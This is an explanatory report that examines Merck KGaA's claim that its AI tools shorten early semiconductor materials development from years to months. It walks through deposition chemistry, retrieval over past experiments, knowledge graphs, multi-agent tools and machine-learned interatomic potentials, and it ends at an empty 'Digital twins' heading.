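# Merck's claim that AI cuts early semiconductor materials development from years to months

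## What Merck said and how a new chip material is developed

Merck KGaA is a science and technology company based in Darmstadt, Germany. Its electronics business makes many of the speciality chemicals that chip manufacturers use to lay down, pattern and flatten the layers of a chip. In July 2026 the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES reported that Merck had cut the early development of new semiconductor materials from two or three years to a few months. Merck credited its own AI platform, Elvis, together with digital twins and a program that plans experiments by Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for choosing what to test next, and a digital twin is a computer model of a particular process or machine that engineers update with measurements from it.

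Rebecca Kuo (2026) reported the claim from Germany in *Merck makes 'AI for AI' its new semiconductor materials strategy*, which DIGITIMES published on 23 July. Only subscribers can read the full text. The free part names the tools but ends before any figures, so other readers cannot check Merck's exact wording, who at the company gave the figures, or which materials they apply to.

DIGITIMES published a Chinese version two days earlier, *「AI for AI」成半導體材料新戰略* (2026), roughly "'AI for AI' becomes the new strategy in semiconductor materials". The second half of its headline attributes to Merck the statement that AI does not replace scientists. Its open summary also lists another tool, a company-wide knowledge platform called Melinda.

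"AI for AI" appears to mean that Merck uses AI to develop materials for the chips that run AI. In a paid article in a German engineering magazine, *So arbeitet ein KI-gestütztes Unternehmen in der Praxis* (2026), Merck likewise presented itself as both a user of AI in research and a supplier to the makers of AI hardware. Merck has a commercial reason to advertise speed, because new generations of chips tend to call for new materials, and a supplier whose candidate arrives late may have to wait for the next generation. Kuo (2026), in *Merck ramps up AI semiconductor materials push as Level Up nears completion*, reported Merck's view that chip manufacturing is approaching atomic-scale production as it moves from the 2-nanometre generation towards 1.4 nanometres.

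### Which Merck, and what it sells

The Merck in this report is Merck KGaA, which began as the Engel Pharmacy in Darmstadt in 1668 (Kuo, 2026, *Merck's origins trace back to 358-year-old Engel Pharmacy*). The American drug company Merck & Co. is a separate company that was its US branch until becoming independent during the First World War. Merck KGaA holds the rights to the name everywhere except the United States and Canada, where, according to CHEManager's *Merck KGaA*, its electronics business trades as EMD Electronics.

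Electronics is the smallest of Merck KGaA's three sectors, after life science and healthcare. Kai Beckmann, then its head, told Investment Reports (2025) that it had 8,200 of the group's more than 60,000 employees. *Empowering Tomorrow* (Beckmann, 2024), a talk at the trade fair SEMICON Europe, gave the sector's 2023 sales as €3.66 billion. *默克高層主管賓·韓下月調派台灣 承諾加碼半導體研發投資* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei, said semiconductors bring in about 80% of the sector's revenue, or some €2.8 billion. Merck puts its electronics research and development staff at about 1,100. Benjamin Hein has led the business since May 2026.

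Chip makers build chips layer by layer on silicon wafers, repeating a few operations many times. They deposit a film, print a pattern on it, etch away the parts the pattern leaves bare, and flatten the surface. Each operation uses up its own kind of material.

Precursors are the chemicals used in the first operation. They enter a closed chamber as vapour, react on the wafer and leave a thin film. These films become the conducting and insulating layers of the chip. Beckmann told Investment Reports that thin-film materials were Merck's "sweet spot".

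Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings for the printing step. A machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, the light changes how easily the exposed areas dissolve, and a developer liquid washes the soluble areas away. The remaining coating serves as a stencil for etching. Chip makers flatten the wafer with polishing slurries, which are liquids containing fine abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. A pad rubs the slurry against the wafer, the chemicals soften the surface, and the particles wear down its high points. Merck also sells gases for etching and deposition, and the equipment that delivers them. At a Seoul trade fair in 2025, it also showed spin-on dielectrics, according to The Korea Times' *Merck highlights materials solutions for new chip architectures at SEMICON Korea* (2025). These are insulators applied to the wafer as a liquid to fill narrow gaps.

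The differences matter for any claim about development time. A photoresist or a slurry is a mixture, and much of the work is adjusting ingredients and proportions. A precursor is usually a single compound, so chemists have to find the right molecule before they can adjust anything. Improving a known slurry and finding a new precursor could both be called "developing a new material", but there is no reason to expect them to take equally long. The open text of Kuo's article doesn't indicate which kind Merck meant.

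### From a wanted property to a material in production

One example is molybdenum dioxydichloride (MoO₂Cl₂), a current Merck precursor that leaves a film of molybdenum metal. Merck opened a plant for it in Eumseong, South Korea, on 22 October 2026. Chemists have known the compound for well over a century, so AI wasn't needed to invent it, but it still has to meet the same demands as a newly designed molecule.

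Development starts with a property that a chip maker needs. As the wires inside a chip get narrower, their electrical resistance rises, so they waste more power and produce more heat. *머크 CEO "한국 고객 요구에 신속 대응"⋯음성서 차세대 반도체 소재 생산* (황, 2026) explains that molybdenum is a candidate to replace tungsten in such wires. Its main use so far is in 3D NAND, a type of flash memory that stacks hundreds of layers, where the metal has to form an even film inside narrow, deep structures. Besides low resistance, a working specification sets limits on impurities and on the process temperature, since heat can damage layers already on the wafer. Beckmann said that Merck can measure purity down to parts per billion, and that its researchers look about two chip generations ahead, to what customers will introduce in the next five to ten years.

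**Candidate search.** A typical precursor consists of a metal atom with other atoms or groups of atoms, called ligands, attached to it. The ligands determine most of the precursor's behaviour and must meet conflicting requirements. The molecule must evaporate easily but survive the heating. It must react with the surface of the wafer but not with other precursor molecules on the way there. Its ligands must leave completely, because any residue contaminates the film.

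The number of possible molecules grows quickly with the number of available ligands. Suppose a metal has room for four ligands and a chemist has 50 to choose from. Allowing repeats, and ignoring how the ligands are arranged around the metal, that gives 292,825 molecules. Beckmann spoke of picking the right molecule "from billions of options", and said that algorithms let Merck avoid 99% of experiments. That figure is a share of experiments, not of development time, and the time saved is much smaller if the remaining 1% contains the molecules that are hardest to make.

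**Small-scale synthesis.** A chemist then has to make the candidate, usually a few grams at first, purify it, and check that its evaporation and shelf life match the predictions. Some candidates fail here because nobody finds a practical way to make them. Merck KGaA has acknowledged that the 380,000 new materials proposed by one software tool existed only in theory, and that nobody had tested them or knew whether they could be produced in larger quantities.

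**Film tests.** The compound now goes into a deposition chamber. In atomic layer deposition, the most controlled way of growing a film, the chamber first receives a pulse of precursor vapour. Molecules attach to the surface until no free sites remain, and then the attachment stops by itself. A neutral gas sweeps out the excess. A pulse of a second chemical removes the ligands, another sweep clears the waste, and the cycle starts again. With hydrogen as the second chemical, the overall reaction for the molybdenum compound is:

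MoO₂Cl₂ + 3 H₂ → Mo + 2 H₂O + 2 HCl

The metal stays, while the oxygen leaves as water and the chlorine as hydrogen chloride. One cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms. At 0.1 nanometres per cycle, a 10-nanometre film takes 100 cycles. Because attachment stops once the surface is full, the film can grow to the same thickness at the bottom of a deep hole as at the top, as 3D NAND requires.

Researchers then measure the film's thickness, resistance, purity and evenness. If the result is poor, they change the temperature and the length of the pulses or look for a different molecule. Beckmann's 2024 slides show the same loop for etch gases. Merck starts from customer requirements, designs molecules on a computer, predicts their performance, makes them on a small scale and tests how well they etch. It then relates structure to performance to improve the next design. Beckmann says this work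 produced a library of gases with more than 90% lower emissions than common etch gases such as CF₄.

The length of early development depends heavily on how many times a team repeats this loop and how long each round takes. With invented numbers, 30 rounds of four weeks take 120 weeks, or a little over two years, while 10 rounds of two weeks take less than five months. A drop of the size Merck reports is therefore arithmetically possible without an extraordinary tool, if both numbers fall. Software can reduce the number of rounds, but it does less to shorten each round when most of that time goes into making the compound or waiting for a deposition chamber.

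A few grams are enough for a laboratory, but a chip maker needs a steady supply of identical quality. To scale up, Merck has to turn the laboratory recipe into a plant process, keep impurities down in larger batches, and find a container and delivery method that do not spoil the product. Delivery is a particular problem for the molybdenum compound, which is a solid at room temperature and has to reach the chamber as a steady stream of vapour. Merck sells it with a supply system called CK VAPOR, which it says it designed to use more than 99% of the material.

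**Qualification and production.** The chip maker then runs its own tests, first on the material and later on working chips, before it allows the material into production. Merck expects that the new Eumseong plant and the Ansan site, which builds the supply systems, will help it respond faster when Korean customers test a material or change a process. Merck also hopes molybdenum will spread from 3D NAND to DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and to logic chips, but each of those uses brings new tests.

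### What "early-stage" covers

The freely available text of the DIGITIMES reports does not define early-stage development. The term most naturally refers to the work of getting from a desired property to a candidate worth offering to a chip maker for testing.

| Stage | What completes it | Part of early-stage development? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted property | A list of requirements | Unclear: the clock may start before or after the list is ready |
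| Candidate search | A shortlist of molecules | Yes |
| Small-scale synthesis | A few grams of pure compound | Yes |
| Film tests | A film that meets the requirements in Merck's own laboratory | Yes |
| Scale-up | Samples for customers, later production volumes | Unclear for samples, no for production volumes |
| Qualification | The chip maker's approval | No |
| Production | Regular deliveries | No |

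The uncertainty about samples could affect the size of the claimed saving. Beckmann's etch-gas sequence ends with a "quick scale-up for customer sampling", so Merck may well count that step as part of the early work. If the old figure of two to three years included it and the new figure of a few months does not, part of the saving comes from leaving that step out.

Closer cooperation with customers makes early development even harder to separate from qualification. The two stages overlap when a chip maker tests a rough candidate while Merck is still improving it, so no single date divides them. At SEMICON Taiwan in September 2026, Hein argued that suppliers have to work with chip makers from the start of process development, as 何 reported. *SEMI半導體材料聯盟成立 串聯全球資源強化半導體材料供應鏈競爭力* (蘇, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Doris Hsu, head of the wafer maker GlobalWafers and co-chair of a new industry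 alliance for materials. Hsu said that testing cannot wait until the manufacturing process is fixed. She wants the alliance to shorten the whole route from development through testing to mass production, which is much longer than the one Merck's figures cover.

Merck's own paid article gives a reason why it matters that the claim covers only early development. Merck wrote that many uses of AI so far concentrate on early research, while process development, scale-up, technology transfer, quality assurance and supply chains often change less, so the bottleneck moves elsewhere. The company was writing about industry in general and used the search for drug candidates as its example, but the reasoning also applies to chip materials. Saving two years in the search for a precursor brings it to market two years sooner only if the later stages have the capacity to take it on.

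Beckmann also told Investment Reports that data analytics and predictive models let Merck deal with problems in research, quality and supply chains in "days and weeks" instead of months or years. That statement does not support the July 2026 figures, because solving a problem with an existing product is a different task from developing a new one.

### The tools

The fullest public list of Merck's tools comes from Surésh Rajaraman, chief technology officer of Merck Electronics. In the abstract of a talk for SEMICON Taiwan, *Advancing Materials Innovation Velocity with AI*, Rajaraman blamed slow development on scattered data, manual searches for knowledge, and laboratories that run too few experiments.

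Merck has an in-house large language model, a program that works with ordinary written language, for the first two problems. The model retrieves information from the company's internal reports. Alongside it, Merck has a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for example between a compound, an experiment and its result. The graph also records the source of each fact and restricts who may see it.

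The candidate search uses machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models that learn from quantum calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They need far less computation than the quantum calculations, which makes large simulations practical. In the laboratory, machine-learning-guided experimentation uses a statistical model to propose the next test from the results so far. Rajaraman also listed equipment and working habits that are not specific to AI: high-throughput process development (running many small experiments in a short time), advanced metrology (measuring the results precisely), and standard procedures for experiments. These still matter to the AI work, because a model learns little from measurements that two laboratories took in different ways.

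Matching this list to the names in the DIGITIMES reports takes some guesswork, because Elvis, Melinda and digital twins do not appear in Rajaraman's abstract. Either Elvis or Melinda could be the product through which researchers use the language model. Digital twins fit best in later work, where engineers adjust a deposition process or a production plant, so their contribution to early-stage development is the hardest to identify.

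DIGITIMES calls the Bayesian optimisation tool "BaBE", which appears to be BayBE, short for Bayesian Back End, Merck's program for planning experiments. Merck KGaA (2023) released BayBE as open-source software in December 2023 with the Acceleration Consortium, a research group based at the University of Toronto, and said it was already in use in dozens of internal projects. Anyone can download and test the program, and it is the only one of these tools for which Merck has published data.

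Rajaraman wrote that the tools together speed up the path from laboratory to factory more than any one of them could alone. That is plausible, since a better shortlist of molecules helps little if the laboratory has a long queue. But the combined effect also makes it hard to tell how much of the saving comes from each tool, and Rajaraman did not give a duration or estimate each tool's contribution.

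## Searching past experiments with language models

A project to develop a new material starts with finding out what the company already knows. If a colleague in another country tried a similar precursor six years ago and got a film full of pinholes, finding that record can save the team months of work. Merck's electronics business has more than a million such records, and in mid-2026 it was still converting them into a form that software can search.

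### Putting the records in one place

The most detailed account of this work is a job advertisement dated 12 June, *Head of Materials AI* (2026), from Merck's electronics business, EMD Electronics. The business was looking for a manager to "complete global lab digitization", which covers more than 100 instruments and 1.7 million past experiments. The instruments are to send their measurements directly to electronic laboratory notebooks, the databases in which researchers record what they did and what happened. This matters because someone who copies a film thickness by hand can mistype it or leave out the machine settings that explain it.

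The English text lists the instruments as "connected" and the experiments as "migrated", which could describe either a target or finished work. Merck KGaA's *Head of Materials AI*, a version for the German job market, more clearly presents connecting the instruments and "migrating millions of historical experiments" as tasks that the new manager will complete. Neither version gives the share already done. Both are available as copies on recruitment websites.

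EMD Electronics published the advertisement less than six weeks before DIGITIMES reported the shorter development time, so the reduction can't have depended on a complete archive. A partial archive may have been enough for some projects if, for example, the thin-film teams moved their records first. EMD Electronics also wrote that AI, automation and connected data would reshape research "over the next several years", whereas DIGITIMES described the reduction as already achieved. Both statements could be true if the figure of a few months comes from a few early projects.

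Merck is also digitising laboratories outside its electronics business. In April, the software company Uncountable (2026) announced that Merck had chosen it to modernise the central analytical laboratories, which serve all three of the group's sectors. A precursor's purity measurement could therefore be stored in a different system from the test results for the film made from it. Merck has warned that AI models can hardly detect important connections when data stays in separate systems.

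### From a question to an answer with sources

Rajaraman's talk abstract mentions an in-house language model that retrieves information from Merck's reports. Merck has not published the model's design, but most retrieval systems follow the same steps. Suppose a researcher asks, "Has anyone grown molybdenum films from MoO₂Cl₂ below 400 °C, and what went wrong?"

Before anyone searches, a program splits every report into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A 40-page report on a dozen precursors covers too many subjects to match any one question well. Very short passages also work poorly, because they can separate a sentence like "the film was hazy at this temperature" from the one that gives the temperature. Designers often let neighbouring passages overlap, and attach the report's title, date and compound names to each one.

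An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. The model is a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For example, "The film had pinholes" and "we saw small voids in the layer" get similar vectors, although they have few words in common.

The question goes through the same network. The program then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's vector. A common measure is cosine similarity:

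similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The program computes q · p by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The terms |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a toy example with three numbers per vector, the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a passage about molybdenum films is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a passage about a polishing slurry is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the molybdenum passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the slurry passage scores 0.36.

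In the last step, the program gives the language model the question and the highest-ranking passages, perhaps ten. It also instructs the model to answer only from these passages and cite one for each statement. The model might write "Two runs at 380 °C left chlorine in the film (report 57, page 4)", and the researcher can open that page to check.

Searching by similarity of meaning is unreliable for exact details. A passage about 350 °C and one about 530 °C can have almost the same vector, as can passages about MoO₂Cl₂ and the related compound MoOCl₄. Many systems therefore also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings.

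The size of Merck's archive is not much of an obstacle. If each of the 1.7 million experiments gave three passages, and each vector had 1,000 four-byte numbers, the vectors would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server. It is harder to know whether the search has found everything relevant. Engineers measure this with recall, the share of all relevant passages that the search returns. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. If the archive holds 20 relevant passages and the search returns ten, eight of them relevant, precision is 80% but recall is only 40%. The researcher doesn't see the other twelve relevant passages, one of which may describe a failure that the team is about to repeat. To measure recall, experts must first find every relevant record for a set of test questions. Merck has published neither recall nor precision figures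 for its system.

Confidentiality also limits what a search can return. Merck KGaA says its AI tools draw on data from customers as well as its own, and some of those customers compete with each other. The program has to remove passages the user isn't allowed to see before the language model receives them, because otherwise the model may include confidential details in its answer. As a result, a researcher may get no result even though a relevant experiment exists.

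### What a knowledge graph adds

Retrieval works best when a few passages contain the whole answer. It is much less suited to a question such as "Which precursors gave pinholes in every run below 400 °C?", because the answer depends on all the runs, not just the ten passages most similar to the question.

A knowledge graph can answer such questions from its links. One deposition run, invented here, might give four of them:

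- Run 101 → used precursor → P
- Run 101 → deposition temperature → 350 °C
- Run 101 → film defect → pinholes
- Run 101 → source → report A, page 4

All four links start from the run. A direct link from P to pinholes would lose the temperature and suggest that P always causes them. With a few more runs, the graph holds the following facts:

| Run | Precursor | Deposition temperature | Film defect | Source |
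|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | P | 350 °C | Pinholes | Report A |
| 102 | P | 420 °C | None found | Report A |
| 103 | P | 350 °C | Not examined | Report B |
| 104 | R | 350 °C | Pinholes | Report C |

A query for all runs with P below 400 °C returns runs 101 and 103. The table records "none found" and "not examined" separately, a distinction that is easily lost in a written summary.

The graph can also show connections that no report mentions. Suppose P and R contain different metals but share a ligand, L. The graph then links the pinholes in runs 101 and 104 to P and R, P and R to L, and L to S, an untested candidate that also contains L. A text search would probably miss this connection, because report C doesn't mention P and there are no reports on S. The connection is only a reason to be careful with S, since the pinholes may have come from a leaking chamber used in both runs. The team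 could check this if the graph also recorded the chamber.

Electronic notebooks can supply much of this information directly because they can have separate fields for the precursor and the temperature. With older reports, a person or a language model has to pick the facts out of ordinary sentences. If a model gets each of the four facts right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for about 81% of the runs (0.95⁴). Researchers can find the mistakes in the rest by following the link to the source page.

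### Dividing the work among agents

In the June advertisement, EMD Electronics also described a "multi-agent AI co-scientist" that it had already deployed. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops with different instructions and tools.

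For the molybdenum question, one agent could break the question into parts and pass them to other agents. A second could search the reports while a third queries the knowledge graph. A fourth could convert the measurements to common units, and a fifth could check each sentence of the draft answer against the passage it cites. This division is an illustration, as Merck has not published how its agents divide the work.

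Besides search, the co-scientist is meant for experiment design, documentation and analysis, according to Merck's *Director, AI Enabled Discovery and Digital R&D*, an undated advertisement for a related post. Both advertisements require the new manager to make it the primary tool for research work, so it did not yet have that role when Merck wrote them. EMD Electronics preferred applicants with experience of "not just building tools, but embedding them in how people work", which suggests that getting scientists to use the software is part of the problem. The director's advertisement credits the AI portfolio with "measurable scientific impact" but gives no measurement.

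Splitting a task among agents also creates more places for it to go wrong. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and every step has to work, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time. A checking agent improves on this only if it catches errors that the other agents miss, which is less likely when all of them run on the same model. If an agent documenting an experiment writes the wrong temperature in a notebook, later searches will also return that error as evidence.

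Public evidence on how reliable such systems are in chemistry comes from outside Merck. In 2025, Adrian Mirza, Nawaf Alampara and colleagues published ChemBench, a test of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, in *Nature Chemistry*. On average, the best language models outscored the best human chemists in the study, but they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident in their answers. Current models are much stronger, but overconfidence is still a risk to consider when building a search tool, because it makes wrong answers harder to spot. ChemBench tests general chemistry, so a high score does not show that a model can find the right report in a company's archive.

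*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* describes a more recent project that went well beyond answering questions, in which the two companies used AI to invent and confirm a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days. The process makes drug-like molecules rather than semiconductor materials, and one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but the result makes Merck's plans for a co-scientist look technically realistic.

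### What is known about Elvis and Melinda

DIGITIMES is the only public source for the names Melinda and Elvis, and neither appears in the job advertisements. Melinda, the knowledge platform, fits the search of past experiments better than Elvis does, but a "knowledge platform" could be a language model with retrieval, a knowledge graph or a well-organised document store. Elvis could be a general assistant for employees or the environment in which Merck's data scientists build their models. DIGITIMES lists Elvis beside the Bayesian optimisation tool and the digital twins, which is some reason to think it is a separate product rather than a collective name for them all.

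No public source identifies Elvis as the co-scientist, although Merck presents both as important AI tools for research. No public source identifies Elvis or Melinda as the in-house language model either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which step of the work Elvis is supposed to have shortened.

### How the search fails

The most damaging problem for these searches is missing records of failed experiments. Researchers tend to report what worked, and may leave a failed attempt in a private file or not record it at all. If a team tried a precursor ten times and reported only the two successes, even a perfect search would show two successes in two attempts, when the true rate is two in ten. An archive in which nearly every experiment succeeded is a sign that failures are missing, and a better language model cannot recover them. Adding the original notebook entries to the archive may help more,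 because they often include runs that never reached a report.

Errors in units are harder to notice. One laboratory may give film growth in nanometres per cycle and another in ångströms, which are ten times smaller. Pressures may be in torr, millibars or pascals, and one torr is about 133 pascals. Results that cluster at two values a factor of 10 or 133 apart suggest that someone dropped or misread a unit. Software can convert units if the records state them, but it can't reconcile two measurements that share a unit and mean different things. For example, "380 °C" may be the heater setting in one report and the wafer temperature in another, and the wafer can be tens of degrees cooler than the heater setting. The standard procedures in Rajaraman's list address this kind of problem at its source.

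A program can quickly detect a citation to a report that does not exist, but it is harder to notice when a real report does not support the sentence that cites it. For example, an answer might cite a report for a run at 380 °C that the team planned but never carried out. A number in the answer that does not appear on the cited page is a warning sign, though it may come from a legitimate conversion.

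The language model is most likely to invent facts when the search finds nothing relevant. It may then draw on its general training and give a plausible temperature for an experiment that nobody did. Developers can test for this by asking about compounds they know are not in the archive and counting how often the system replies that it has no record. Even a correct "no record" does not prove that nobody tried the experiment. Merck says that a company that wants to rely on AI needs, among other things, human oversight and careful validation of model results.

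When the search does work, the time it saves depends mostly on the experiments it makes unnecessary. In the earlier hypothetical project of 30 four-week rounds, or 120 weeks, cutting three weeks of reading to one day shortens the project by less than 3%. Finding an old failure that lets the team skip six rounds shortens it by 24 weeks, or 20%, which still leaves almost two years. Merck cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey that shows a similar gap between personal and company-wide gains. Eighty percent of respondents said AI made them more productive, but the share of companies that could show an effect on their earnings had not changed since the previous year.

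Searching old records is therefore unlikely to cut development from years to months by itself. It also helps least where Merck most needs new materials, because a molecule that nobody has made has no experimental record. The archive may describe similar molecules, but the team still has to predict how the new one will behave.

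## Simulating candidate materials before making them

Researchers can calculate many properties of a molecule that nobody has made, because its behaviour follows from the forces between its electrons and atomic nuclei. They can therefore check a new precursor against many of its requirements before making it. Merck's *Materials Intelligence™ Solutions*, a page for customers, describes simulating "atomic interactions" and predicting material properties for this purpose. The company has not published how accurate its predictions are, so the best evidence on such simulations comes from elsewhere.

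### Quantum calculations and their cost

The molybdenum precursor MoO₂Cl₂ has 92 electrons. An exact quantum description has to cover every possible arrangement of all 92 together, so it is a function of 276 coordinates, three for each electron. No computer could store such a function, even on a very coarse grid.

Density functional theory, or DFT, avoids this by working with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that it is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy of the whole system. For a density n, that energy is

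E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + Exc[n]

plus the repulsion between the nuclei, which is easy to calculate. T is the energy of the electrons' motion, V their attraction to the nuclei and J their repulsion from one another. Exc, the exchange-correlation energy, corrects for quantum effects that the simple forms of T and J leave out. Nobody knows an exact formula for Exc that is practical to use, so every DFT program relies on an approximation.

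The program starts with a guess at the electron density, works out the forces that this density exerts on each electron, and calculates how the electrons would then arrange themselves. This arrangement gives a new density, and the program repeats the cycle until the energy stops changing.

In standard programs, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Simulating 16 times as many atoms, such as 2,592 instead of 162, therefore takes about 4,096 times as long. NVIDIA reports that its software cut one type of DFT simulation from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on a single graphics processor, a speed-up of about 55 times. With cubic growth, that speed-up would let a laboratory simulate only 3.8 times as many atoms in the same time.

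### Learning the energies from examples

The machine-learned interatomic potentials in Rajaraman's list avoid most of these calculations. Such a potential treats the total energy as a sum of contributions from the individual atoms:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

Each contribution depends on the types and positions of the neighbouring atoms, typically those within about half a nanometre. Many current potentials are neural networks that also pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so atoms slightly further away can also affect the contribution. Because each atom has a limited number of neighbours, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

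The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

Here r_i is the position of atom i, and the minus sign means the force points towards lower energy. Suppose stretching a bond by x ångströms raises its energy by 15x² electronvolts (eV), a unit chemists often use at this scale. A stretch of 0.1 ångström then adds 0.15 eV, and the force pulling the atoms back together is 30x, or 3 eV per ångström. With the forces, a program can move every atom a tiny step, recalculate the forces, and repeat, following the material as it heats up or reacts.

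During training, developers adjust the model to reduce its errors in both energy and force. A simple form of the quantity they minimise is

L = w_E (E_model − E_DFT)² + w_F Σ |F_model − F_DFT|²

where the sum runs over all atoms, and the weights w_E and w_F set how much each kind of error counts. A DFT calculation on 162 atoms provides only one total energy but 486 force components, three per atom, so the forces contain far more detail about what happens around each atom.

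The potential will return an energy for any arrangement of atoms, but the energy may be wrong if the arrangement is very unlike its training data. This is a particular risk with new precursors, which may combine a metal and a ligand that never appear together in that data. Reactions are also difficult because they pass through arrangements with half-broken bonds, which are rare in collections of stable structures.

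The most direct check is to run DFT on a sample of the candidate's reactions and compare the results with the model's predictions. Developers can also leave a whole family of ligands out of the training data and then test the model on that family. They can also train several potentials and look for cases where the predictions differ, although all of them may be wrong if their training data share a gap. When a check fails, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on new DFT calculations for the relevant chemistry.

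### What an error in energy does to a prediction

Whether a precursor sticks to a surface depends partly on its adsorption energy:

E_ads = E(surface + molecule) − E(surface) − E(molecule)

Suppose a program gives −1,000.0 eV for a surface, −50.0 eV for a molecule and −1,051.2 eV for the two together. The adsorption energy is the small difference between these large numbers, −1.2 eV, and the negative sign means that attaching releases energy. Even an error of 0.001 eV per atom could add up to 0.16 eV over 162 atoms, although much of it usually cancels because the same atoms appear on both sides of the subtraction.

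A molecule with a negative adsorption energy may still not stay on the surface, because attaching takes away most of the freedom it had in the gas to move and rotate. This loss makes attachment less favorable as the temperature rises.

For a precursor to react with the surface, the atoms also have to pass through an arrangement of higher energy, and the extra energy they need is the reaction barrier. To find it, researchers usually build a chain of intermediate structures between the start and the end of the reaction and let the program relax the chain towards the easiest route. The highest point on that route gives the barrier, E_a. The reaction rate then follows approximately from the Arrhenius equation:

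rate = A exp(−E_a / k_B T)

T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and A describes how often the molecule has a chance to react. At 300 °C, or 573 K, k_B T is 0.0494 eV. If the calculated barrier is 0.1 eV too high, the predicted rate is too low by a factor of exp(0.1/0.0494), or about 7.6. The same error matters more at lower temperatures:

| Error in the barrier | Error in the rate at 150 °C | Error in the rate at 300 °C |
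|---|---|---|
| 0.05 eV | 3.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.10 eV | 16 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.14 eV | 47 times | 17 times |
| 0.20 eV | 241 times | 57 times |

An error of a factor of 7.6 is the difference between one second and almost eight for a team calculating how long a precursor pulse should last. The error matters less if the team only wants to rank its candidates. If the program puts every barrier 0.1 eV too high, all the rates are wrong by the same factor and the order stays the same.

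### A test on deposition chemistry

Kim, Han and Kang (2026), in *From Surface Reactions to Inhibitor Coverage*, measured these errors for molecules that chip makers could use. Samsung Electronics helped fund the work, which concerns area-selective deposition, in which a film grows only on chosen parts of the wafer. Molecules called inhibitors first attach to the other parts and block the precursor there, which can eliminate some of the printing and etching.

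The surface to be blocked was amorphous silicon dioxide, a glass with an irregular structure. Earlier DFT studies often used a crystal instead, because its repeating pattern can be modeled with fewer atoms. Kim and colleagues simulated melting silicon dioxide at up to 6,000 K and cooling it to form the glass, which took about 310,000 time steps. This would take seven months with DFT if we assume one minute per step, but under nine hours with a potential if we assume a tenth of a second per step.

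They used SevenNet-omni, a potential already trained on a wide range of materials, without fine-tuning it. For reactions of three inhibitors and four metal precursors with the glass, its predicted barriers differed from DFT values by 0.14 eV on average. Its reaction energies, the energy differences between the start and end of each reaction, were off by 0.36 eV. The barriers were probably more accurate because each is the energy difference between two similar arrangements on the surface, so more of the error cancels.

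An average error of 0.14 eV is too large for predicting exact growth rates but can be small enough for sorting molecules. The inhibitors released about 1 eV when they reacted with the hydroxyl (OH) groups on the glass, so even with an error of 0.36 eV, the reaction would usually still be judged favourable. The titanium precursor TiCl₄ released only about 0.5 eV, which leaves much less margin for error.

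The team then simulated how densely each inhibitor covers a patch of glass about 6 nanometres wide. The program repeatedly picked a site at random and tried attaching or removing a molecule there. It rejected the move if the incoming molecule would overlap with its neighbours, and otherwise accepted or rejected it based on the reaction energy. In the simulation, an inhibitor called DMATMS used up 2.23 of the 4.11 hydroxyl groups per square nanometre before crowding blocked the rest, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 in laboratory measurements.

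The comparison with a second inhibitor, HMDS, is less convincing. In the simulation, HMDS left 0.59 ± 0.19 sites per square nanometre open to TiCl₄, compared with 0.43 ± 0.06 for DMATMS. In earlier experiments, DMATMS had blocked growth much better, with a selectivity of 0.90 after 100 deposition cycles, compared with 0.13 for HMDS, where 1 means that the film grew only where it should. The simulation ranked the two inhibitors correctly, but the error ranges overlap, and the modest difference in open sites does not explain such a large gap in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues suggest that HMDS also reacts more slowly and may not have had time to reach full coverage.

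The simulation was clearer on whether a precursor damages the inhibitor layer. For one possible reaction, the energy barrier was 1.33 eV with the aluminium precursor TMA and 1.99 eV with TiCl₄. The gap is almost five times the average barrier error, and it agrees with experiments in which TMA partly degraded the inhibitors while TiCl₄ left them intact.

The experiments came first, so these comparisons show that the method can reproduce known results. A harder test would be to rank untried inhibitors and then make them. Agreement with DFT also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because DFT has its own errors. This potential was trained on results from PBE, an approximation that often gives barriers that are too low, so it tends to underestimate them too.

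### How much shorter the list becomes

Even an imperfect simulation can save a lot of laboratory work when good candidates are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible precursors would work. A simulation that accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 95% of the bad ones leaves a shortlist of 585 molecules, of which 90 are good. Chemists who test molecules from the shortlist at random need six or seven attempts per success on average, compared with 100 without the simulation.

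Teams run the fastest tests first. They might use simple rules to discard molecules with unsuitable elements, run the potential on those that remain, and save DFT for the best few hundred. A strict cut-off at an early step can discard good molecules when the error is large. If a team wants barriers below 1.0 eV and its potential is typically off by 0.14 eV, it makes sense to keep molecules with predicted barriers up to perhaps 1.2 eV and check them with DFT.

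The ten good molecules that the simulation rejected are hard to recover because nobody makes and tests them. A team can estimate this loss by making a few of the rejected candidates. The shortlist also reflects only the properties that the team simulated, so it can include a precursor that has an ideal surface reaction but is useless because it breaks down in its container after a month.

### Digital twins

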